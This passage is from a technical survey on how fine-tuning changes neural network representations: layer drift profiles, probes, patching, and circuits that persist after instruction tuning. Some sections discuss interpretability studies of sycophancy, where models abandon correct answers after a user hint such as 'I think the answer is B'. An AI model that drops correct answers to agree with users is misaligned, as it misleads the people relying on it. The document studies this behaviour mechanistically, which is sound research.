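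Inherited drift doesn't always grow, however. In the frozen half of GPT-2, the distance fell from 0.091 to 0.016 between the first two measurements. The layers in between may have added strong signals that made the inherited change relatively small.

To separate a layer's own change from what it inherits, one can feed the old network's activations into the fine-tuned layer. Let $f$ be the layer before fine-tuning and $g$ the same layer after it, with inputs $h$ from the old network and $h'$ from the new one. There are three useful comparisons:

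| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $f(h)$ with $g(h')$ | The total drift, as in an ordinary profile |
| $f(h)$ with $g(h)$ | The effect of the layer's own new weights |
| $f(h)$ with $f(h')$ | The effect of its new inputs |

In the example, $f$ and $g$ are identical, so the second comparison gives an R² of 1 for both units, and all the drift is inherited. This control only requires running each fine-tuned layer on the recorded inputs of its old counterpart, so testing every layer takes about as much computation as running the network once more.

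The two effects don't generally add up to the total. If fine-tuning doubles unit $b$ and the next layer halves its weight on $b$, the total drift in that next layer is zero. But applying the halved weight to the old $b$ changes the result, and so does applying the old weight to the doubled $b$, so it is best to report all three comparisons.

*The Convergence Gap* (2026) reports a related experiment that exchanged blocks of hidden units between base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction-tuned models tend to settle on their next token in later layers than base models do. Exchanging the late blocks affected this delay more than exchanging any others, and random changes of matched size did not reproduce this effect. The delay therefore seems to depend partly on the late layers' own weights, not only on changes passed on from earlier layers.

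### Larger weight changes near the output

Another possible cause is that training changes the weights of late layers more. Zhao and colleagues found that the change in OLMo2-13B's attention weights rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last. They suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens as it passes back through the network.

Billa tested this by rescaling every update so that each layer's weights changed by the same 0.1% per step. If larger updates fully explained the slope, it should disappear. The table shows the slopes for models trained further on their original objective. A slope of 0.2 means the fitted Procrustes distance rises by 0.2 from the bottom of the model to the top.

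| Model | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal updates |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.174 | 0.265 |

The slope remained in five of the six models after the updates were equalised, so larger updates are not its only cause. Results for other objectives were more mixed, partly because some of them barely train the early layers, so equalising the updates forces large steps there that are mostly noise.

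Billa takes the surviving slopes as evidence of a depth structure in the models themselves, but changes accumulating across layers could also produce them. Even if every layer's weights change by the same proportion, the last layer's inputs have passed through all the other changed layers, while the first layer receives only the embeddings. Combining equal updates with the control that uses old activations would distinguish the two explanations.

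### Comparing tasks instead of layers

Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*. They trained a small convolutional network from random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared each layer with its random starting point. The early layers again changed less than the late ones. Gonthier and colleagues found the same for a network that learned painting styles from random weights. A random network has no useful edge detectors to preserve, so the small change in its early layers can't mean that they already suited the task.

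In *Unveiling the Dynamics of Transfer Learning Representations* (2024), the same two researchers therefore argue that one should not compare similarity to the starting point across layers to judge which layers matter. They propose comparing each layer with itself on a related task, and they create such tasks by making the labels partly random. For $D$ classes numbered from 0, the new label is

$$y_d=(y+Y)\bmod D,$$

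where $Y$ is a random whole number from 0 to $d$. With ten classes and $d=2$, a picture from class 3 gets the label 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability. With $d=0$ the labels are unchanged, and with $d=9$ they are completely random. The pictures stay the same throughout.

Suppose fine-tuning on the real labels lowers CKA by 0.04 in the first layer and 0.30 in the last, while fine-tuning on random labels lowers it by 0.05 and 0.60. The first layer then changes 80% as much with the real labels as with random ones, and the last layer only 50% as much. In an ordinary profile, the first layer would have seemed hardly to matter.

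In the 2022 experiments, more random labels led to less change, especially in the early layers, when training started from random weights, but to more change, including in the early layers, when it started from pre-trained weights. After fine-tuning on completely random labels, the activations resembled those of the original random network more than those of the pre-trained one. Goerttler and Obermayer call this unlearning. The 2024 paper adds that it tends to happen in smaller networks, while larger ones still use what they learned.

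They also fine-tuned the network on two tasks with meaningful labels, one with the CIFAR-10 classes renumbered and one with photographs of house numbers. Both tasks changed the early layers more than the original labels did, but far less than random labels did. Fine-tuning can change the early layers considerably, so if it changes them little on a real task, the reason is at least partly that they are already useful for it.

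### The same two models on different text

A profile depends on the inputs, as a single unit's R² does. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. For each text, they found the ten other texts with the most similar last-token activations in each model, and counted how many of these neighbours the two models shared. The models shared many neighbours at all corresponding depths on web text, but far fewer in the later layers on prompts from a test of instruction following.

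The last token may partly explain this. At the end of an instruction, the tuned model is about to answer, while the base model may be about to continue the instruction. At the end of a news article, the two models have similar text to predict. Someone who measured the change only on web text would have concluded that instruction tuning changed Gemma very little.

The choice of inputs sometimes matters less. When Billa repeated the BERT-base measurements with random Wikipedia sentences instead of statements about mathematics and relations, the profiles kept their shape.

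### Profiles that peak in the middle

The slope can be positive even when the change peaks in the middle of the model. When Billa trained Pythia-160m to give a sentence similar vectors despite random noise, the Procrustes distance was 0.13 near the bottom of the model, 1.18 at 40% of its depth and 0.57 at the top. The slope of the fitted line is still 0.42, so this run counts among the 189. The same model's slope with equal updates is 0.000, even though the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.96 and fell back to 0.48.

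In GPT-2, the profile is extreme in the other direction. On its original objective, one minus CKA was about 0.001 throughout the middle of the model and 0.596 in the last layer. As with any CKA score, a few coordinates with extreme values could hide changes in the middle layers. Common software applies a final normalisation to the last layer's activations but not to the others. If Billa's measurements include it, part of the jump may come from comparing two different kinds of activation.

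*LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.2 that can process images. Layer 17 of 40 changed most, with the lowest CKA with the original model (0.395), but simple classifiers could read flood depth most easily from layers 23 to 38.

A single direction can also change most at a different depth from the activations as a whole. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. In each layer of both models, Nabi subtracted the average activation on factual questions from the average on mathematical ones to get a direction that separates the two. The cosine similarity between the two models' directions was high in the earliest layers, fell to a low of 0.17 around layer 15 of 28, and partly recovered later. But the average cosine distance between the models'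 whole activation vectors rose from 0.013 in the first layer to its highest value, 0.511, in the last.

The two kinds of question remained almost perfectly separable after training, so the model had kept the distinction but represented it differently. Part of the dip may come from difficulty estimating the direction, since Nabi's two methods agreed least around layer 15 even within one model. Nabi also used a trained model that someone else had published, so changes other than the reinforcement learning may have contributed to the difference.

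### Which layers to freeze

People often use these profiles to decide which layers to freeze. If the early layers hardly change during full fine-tuning, freezing them should save computation with little loss of performance. Agrawal and colleagues tested this by training only layers 6 and 7 and the new classifier. Scene classification accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 52.2% when they trained every layer. Freezing the early layers lowered the object detection score from 54.1 to 53.3, but with nearly three times as many labelled objects, it lowered the score from 59.2 to 56.0. The small changes in early layers evidently mattered more once there was enough data.

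The example with units $a$ and $b$ shows how a small change in an early layer can cause a large one later. Unit $b$ changed only slightly, but freezing it would have prevented the complete change in the unit that computes the difference.

The opposite strategy, training only the layers that change most, does badly on some tasks. *DiaBlo* (2025) trained eight layers at a time in Llama3-8B and tested the model on school mathematics.

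| Layers trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60.67% |
| 8–15 | 58.92% |
| 16–23 | 40.47% |
| 24–31 | 31.63% |

Zhao and colleagues obtained a similar result by adding small trainable matrices to one part of the model at a time. OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% on the same kind of mathematics when they put the matrices in a single intermediate fifth of the layers, compared with 28% when they spread about the same number of parameters over all layers. OLMo2-1B scored 13.5% when they used only the last fifth, compared with 19% for all layers. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found that weight changes about 60% of the way through the model correlated most strongly with improvements in performance.

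Changing an early layer also changes the inputs to later layers. Training only layers 0 to 7 would change the activations of layers 8 to 31 as well, so the measured change might still peak near the output.

Billa used the profile to choose which layers would get trainable matrices, with mixed results. In Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, choosing the layers with the most drift worked better than choosing at random in five of six comparisons. In BERT-base it helped with only one of three objectives. Spreading the matrices over all layers was usually best in both models. Billa also trained progressively more layers, starting from the output. Training only the top two layers brought Mamba within 5% of the loss from full fine-tuning on its original objective, while BERT-base needed its top six. Both needed every layer for the objective that gives sentences similar vectors.

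A profile can therefore help identify which layers to try freezing, as long as it comes from full fine-tuning on the same task with a similar amount of data. The direct way to test whether those layers can safely stay frozen is to freeze them and measure accuracy on the new task.

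## Whether stable activations mean that a feature has survived

Saying that a feature has survived fine-tuning can mean that the unit responds as it did before, that the information it carried can still be read from the layer, or that the network still uses that information to produce its output. R² tests only the first of these.

### Three tests that can disagree

Researchers usually test whether a property, such as whether a picture shows fur, can be read from a layer's activations by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from those activations. To test whether the network uses a unit, they have to change the unit's activation. Ablation replaces it with zero or its average, and activation patching replaces it with the unit's activation on a different input. If the output changes, the network was using the unit for something.

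Suppose that before fine-tuning, one unit in a layer detects fur and no other unit does. The table shows how the tests can disagree.

| What fine-tuning does | R² of the unit | Probe for fur | Effect of switching the unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero | 1 | Perfect | None |
| Reverses the sign of its outgoing weights | 1 | Perfect | As large as before, but in the opposite direction |
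| Mixes it evenly with an unrelated unit, and the next layer undoes the mixing | 0.5 | Perfect | Halves the fur signal |
| Turns it into a detector of grass | 0 | No better than guessing | Possibly large, but unrelated to fur |

In the first row, the unit still detects fur perfectly, but nothing later in the network depends on its output. In the second, fur now counts against whatever it used to support. The last row is a reason not to rely on ablation alone, since the network can depend heavily on a unit that no longer serves its original function.

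The measured effect also depends on the kind of intervention. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on pictures without fur and 11 on pictures with it, and the next layer multiplies it by 2. Ablating the unit by setting its activation to zero on a picture with fur removes 22 from the next layer's sum, of which 20 is unrelated to fur. Patching in the value from a matching picture without fur removes only 2, which is the fur signal. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* makes the same distinction for attention heads. Patching isolates the part of a head's output that depends on the user's stated opinion, while ablation also removes the head's other functions.

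For small changes, the effect of patching one unit is approximately

$$\Delta y\approx\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}\,\big(a(x')-a(x)\big),$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on the original input, $a(x')$ is its activation on the other input, and $y$ is the output of interest. R² concerns only the activations. The slope $\partial y/\partial a$ depends on the later layers, which fine-tuning may have changed, so even a perfect R² cannot guarantee continued use.

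### What probes can still read

A trained probe can detect information that has moved or changed form. Li and colleagues used a stricter test when they put the original last layer back on their dog network, because that layer can only use information in the old format.

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, fine-tuned three early transformers on six tasks, such as judging sentiment. They then trained probes to label each word's part of speech. Each model has 9,984 neurons, where a neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output. They ranked these neurons by their weights in the probe and trained new probes on only the top 500 or the bottom 500. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with the range across the six fine-tuned versions.

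| Model | Top 500, before | Top 500, after | Bottom 500, before | Bottom 500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.0 | 95.8–96.0 | 94.9 | 93.9–94.8 |
| RoBERTa | 96.7 | 95.4–95.8 | 95.3 | 60.4–91.9 |
| XLNet | 96.5 | 94.7–95.2 | 91.2 | 10.3–88.1 |

Parts of speech remained readable in every model, but in RoBERTa and XLNet far fewer neurons carried the information after fine-tuning. A single probe on the whole network would have missed this change. Probes on individual layers lost accuracy from about layer 5 onwards in these two models, and mostly only after layer 9 in BERT.

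Durrani and colleagues also found that the top neurons in RoBERTa and XLNet shifted towards the lower layers, which they describe as relocation. But this shift could occur without the lower layers gaining any information. If neurons in many layers carry the same information and the upper ones lose it, the probe will rely more on the lower ones. The layer probe results fit this explanation, since the fine-tuned versions of these two models did not outperform the pre-trained ones at any layer.

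A probe can also learn to predict labels that the network doesn't represent. To check for this, Durrani and colleagues trained probes on a control task solvable only by memorising a label for each word. For BERT, a probe on all the neurons reached about 82% on this task, compared with 96% on the real task of predicting parts of speech. With only the top 500 neurons, accuracy on the control task fell to about 64%, while accuracy on the real task barely changed. The smaller probe's accuracy is therefore better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech.

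None of this shows that the fine-tuned models use parts of speech, and Durrani and colleagues leave that question to causal analysis. In their closest test, they removed six layers at a time. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 84.4% without its top six layers and to 61.6% without its bottom six. BERT's fell from 84.0% to 81.2% without its top six and to 78.4% without its bottom six. Durrani and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa loses more accuracy without its bottom layers because its linguistic information sits mainly there. That may be right, but removing six layers also removes much besides linguistic information. A more specific test would remove only the directions that the probe relies on and then measure accuracy on the task.

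### A circuit that kept working

The best evidence for continued use comes from circuits, sets of components that together carry out a task. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the", so the next word should be "apple". They used patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads. They then tested the same 72 heads, identified by number, in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average.

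| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, only the 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1%, so the heads had evidently kept their roles. Further patching showed that the heads also split the task in the same way, with some finding the position of the right box in the text and passing it on, and others using that position to fetch the object. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the fetching heads from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to that of the fine-tuned model. Llama-7B's later layers could therefore use the fine-tuned activations without adjustment.

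Prakash and colleagues also searched for the circuit again in Goat and found 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72. They infer that fine-tuning added components to the circuit. But their search ranks heads and has no natural cut-off, and they started with 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for Goat before pruning. That choice may explain much of the difference in size. The larger circuit also scored 77% in Llama-7B, higher than both the smaller circuit and the whole model, so at least some of the additional heads could already help with the task before fine-tuning.

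Their ablations also show why switching components off one at a time isn't enough. Without any of its 68 fetching heads, Goat still answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 14% for guessing among the objects. Other heads may have served as backups. If a unit has a good backup, ablating it alone has little effect, even if the network normally relies on it.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found another circuit that predates fine-tuning, which makes models abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three of the five instruction-tuned models they tested, resetting eight heads to their activity without the hint undid 69–92% of these changes, while resetting eight random heads undid at most 8%. Copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into a tuned model barely changed how often it followed hints,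 so most of the difference between base and tuned models in how often they follow hints must lie elsewhere.

Most of the base models followed hints in plain text, but in chat format they rarely answered correctly, so they had few correct answers to abandon. Someone who tested only the chat format might therefore have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning created the circuit. About 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints were enough to make the base version of Llama-3.1-8B follow hints in chat format. Resetting the eight heads that Gupta and colleagues had identified in Meta's instruction-tuned version undid 54–73% of the resulting changes of answer.

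For single neurons, the clearest cases are extreme ones. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off the same three neurons in base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen raised perplexity from single digits to tens of thousands. In several Llama models, switching off seven neurons raised it to millions. The study attributes this to the architecture, but weights inherited from pre-training would explain it at least as well. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, also found a very small set of essential neurons, and conclude that pre-training largely determines which ones they are. Such neurons are clearly still in use after fine-tuning, but they may be poor evidence about a typical neuron with a modest effect on one task.

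### Where activations change and where components matter

If drift meant that a network was reorganising its most important components, those components should be in the layers that change most. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* tested this in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, using two data sets per task. They estimated the importance of each connection between components with a version of the formula above, multiplying the output's sensitivity to a signal by how much the signal changed when they blanked out the informative words. They then added up the scores of the top 400 connections by layer.

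Importance was concentrated in a few layers, and these were often not the layers where attention patterns had changed most. The study describes the relation as weak, based on comparing the two layer-wise profiles rather than on a correlation coefficient. The importance scores are also imprecise, since patching 400 random connections lowered performance by 44–67%, compared with 79–86% for the top 400.

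The study is good evidence against using drift to find the important layers. It is weaker evidence on whether stable components are still in use, because it calculates importance only after fine-tuning. A component that was equally important before and after would have low drift and high importance. It would therefore add to the mismatch between the two measures, even though its feature had survived in every sense.

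In one of its experiments, which addresses the question more directly, the researchers fine-tuned models on one task while freezing the components that this task shared with another. In all nine combinations, scores on the other task were between 2% and 84% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that keeping components unchanged helps to preserve their use. Freezing the same number of other components would have been a useful control, since freezing any large part of a model also limits how much it can forget.

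Large drift doesn't necessarily harm performance either. *DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026) fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which writes text by gradually filling in masked words. It added an objective that trains the model to predict its own internal summary of a heavily masked text from a lightly masked version. After gentle fine-tuning on school mathematics, the average cosine distance from the original activations was 3.6 times as large as with ordinary fine-tuning. But accuracy on the mathematics problems was higher (67.1% compared with 65.2%), and the loss on held-out Wikipedia text was slightly below that of the original model. The general knowledge score was 57.5%, compared with 57.4% before fine-tuning.

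The ratio of 3.6 comes from a single run and doesn't measure the absolute size of the drift. With more aggressive training, the ratio was 1.4, and in a second model it was 1.3. Nam's measure also differs from unit-wise R². It averages each text's activations and, like Chopra's raw cosine, doesn't subtract the mean, so it counts a constant shift as drift, unlike the fitted R².

Nam's other runs show that drift is still informative. Drift correlated with the increase in loss on Wikipedia text at 0.94 across ten runs with ordinary fine-tuning and at 0.75 across ten runs with the added objective, a difference that is not statistically significant. Among models trained in the same way, those that drifted more tended to forget more, but models trained with the added objective forgot less at similar levels of drift. A threshold for harmful drift that works for one training method may therefore not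 work for another.

### Does instruction tuning replace the neurons for a task?

About three quarters of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B kept their top token after instruction tuning. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* seems to contradict this. For naming capital cities and for subject-verb agreement, the researchers recorded activations on eight prompts with the relevant property and eight without it. In the base model and again in its instruction-tuned version, they ranked every neuron by the difference between its average activations on the two sets of prompts and selected the top 200.

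| Task | Shared neurons, Llama-3.2-1B | Shared neurons, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Naming capitals | 29 of 200 (14.5%) | 58 of 200 (29%) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 39 of 200 (19.5%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning largely replaces individual neurons, but the overlap is far above chance. Llama-3.2-1B has 131,072 such neurons, so two random lists of 200 would share fewer than one on average. Most of the selected neurons are in the last three layers, but even allowing for that, the expected overlap is only one or two.

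The two results also measure different things. A neuron's top token depends on its weights, while its place in the top 200 depends on its activations on 16 prompts, and those activations include any drift inherited from earlier layers. Prompt format could also affect that place. The researchers recorded activations at the last token, which would be a formatting marker if the instruction-tuned model received its prompts in chat format. The paper doesn't specify the format.

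Selecting by rank reduces the overlap further. Suppose the scores in Llama-3.2-1B follow a bell curve. The cutoff for the top 200 neurons is then about 3.17 standard deviations from the mean, and lowering it by 5% would add about 140 neurons to the list. A small change in scores can therefore move many neurons across the cutoff, as with dictionary features near a TopK cutoff. The next table shows how many neurons the two lists would share at different correlations between the two models' scores across all neurons.

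| Correlation between the scores | Expected overlap of the top 200 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 15% |

On this rough calculation, the reported overlaps correspond to correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8. Real scores probably have more extreme values than a bell curve, so the true correlations could be quite different. Some neurons outside the overlap may have moved from 150th place to 250th, so an overlap of 14.5% doesn't mean that the other 85.5% have lost their roles. But a correlation of 0.7 would leave about half the variance in the new scores unexplained, so the overlaps may also reflect a good deal of real change.

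One could test how many of the 200 neurons reflect the task by repeating the selection in the same model with 16 new prompts. If the two lists shared only 60 neurons, most of each list would depend on incidental features of the prompts. Rankings by estimated causal importance can also be unstable. In the study of where activations change and where components matter, blanking out the informative words with a different word gave connection rankings that correlated at only 0.71–0.72 with the original. The top 400 connections for two data sets of the same task overlapped by 8% to 51%.

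Selecting components by their causal effect can nevertheless give much more stable lists. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compared the ten heads with the strongest patching effects in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The two models shared seven of the ten in the early layers and nine in the late layers, while chance would give about 0.2 shared heads. Across all heads, the effects in the two models correlated at 0.68 in the early layers and 0.96 in the late ones. However, a model has far fewer heads than neurons, and a single head does much more, so neurons may not be as stable.

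*CRANE* (2026) selects neurons for a particular language in the base version of Llama 2 7B, either by their causal relevance or by their activation, then switches off the same neurons in the chat version. Switching off the neurons selected by causal relevance made the chat model worse at that language, while switching off those selected by activation had only small and inconsistent effects. A list of the most strongly responding neurons may therefore be a poor guide to which neurons the model uses, even if fine-tuning leaves the list unchanged.

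### Testing whether R² predicts continued use

None of these studies measured R² and causal effects for the same units before and after fine-tuning. An experiment that did so could go as follows:

1. Choose a feature that affects the outputs of the pre-trained network, and collect pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. Use a format that both networks can handle.
2. Fine-tune copies of the network on several tasks. Some should need the feature, and others should make it useless or misleading.
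3. Calculate each unit's R² on a separate set of inputs.
4. Patch each unit between the two inputs of a pair, in both the old and the new network, and record the size and direction of the effect on the same output.
5. Use half of the pairs to select units with a clear effect in the old network, then compare their old and new effects on the other half.

The variety of tasks in step 2 is important because, if every task needed the feature, most units would probably stay in use whatever their R². The experiment then couldn't show whether R² distinguishes units that the network has stopped using from those it still uses. The separate halves in step 5 keep chance from exaggerating the old effects of the selected units.

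Patching all 2,048 units of ResNet-101's last hidden layer on 500 pairs would take about a million partial runs for each network. The slope formula estimates every unit's effect from a few runs per pair, and patching a sample of units would show how accurate those estimates are. It would also help to patch groups of similar units together, so that backup units don't hide their effects.

If units with an R² above 0.9 nearly always kept their effect, and units with a low R² often lost it, R² could replace patching and would take less compute. If units with a high R² kept anywhere from none to all of their old effect, R² would be evidence only about how units respond, not about their effects. R² should also be compared with a simpler predictor, the change in each unit's outgoing weights, which directly detects a unit whose outgoing weights have gone to zero.

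Copying a unit's old activations into the new network would help to explain any loss of effect. If this restored the effect, the unit's responses had changed; otherwise, the later layers had probably stopped using the unit's output. Prakash and colleagues did the reverse with attention heads, copying activations from the fine-tuned network into the original.
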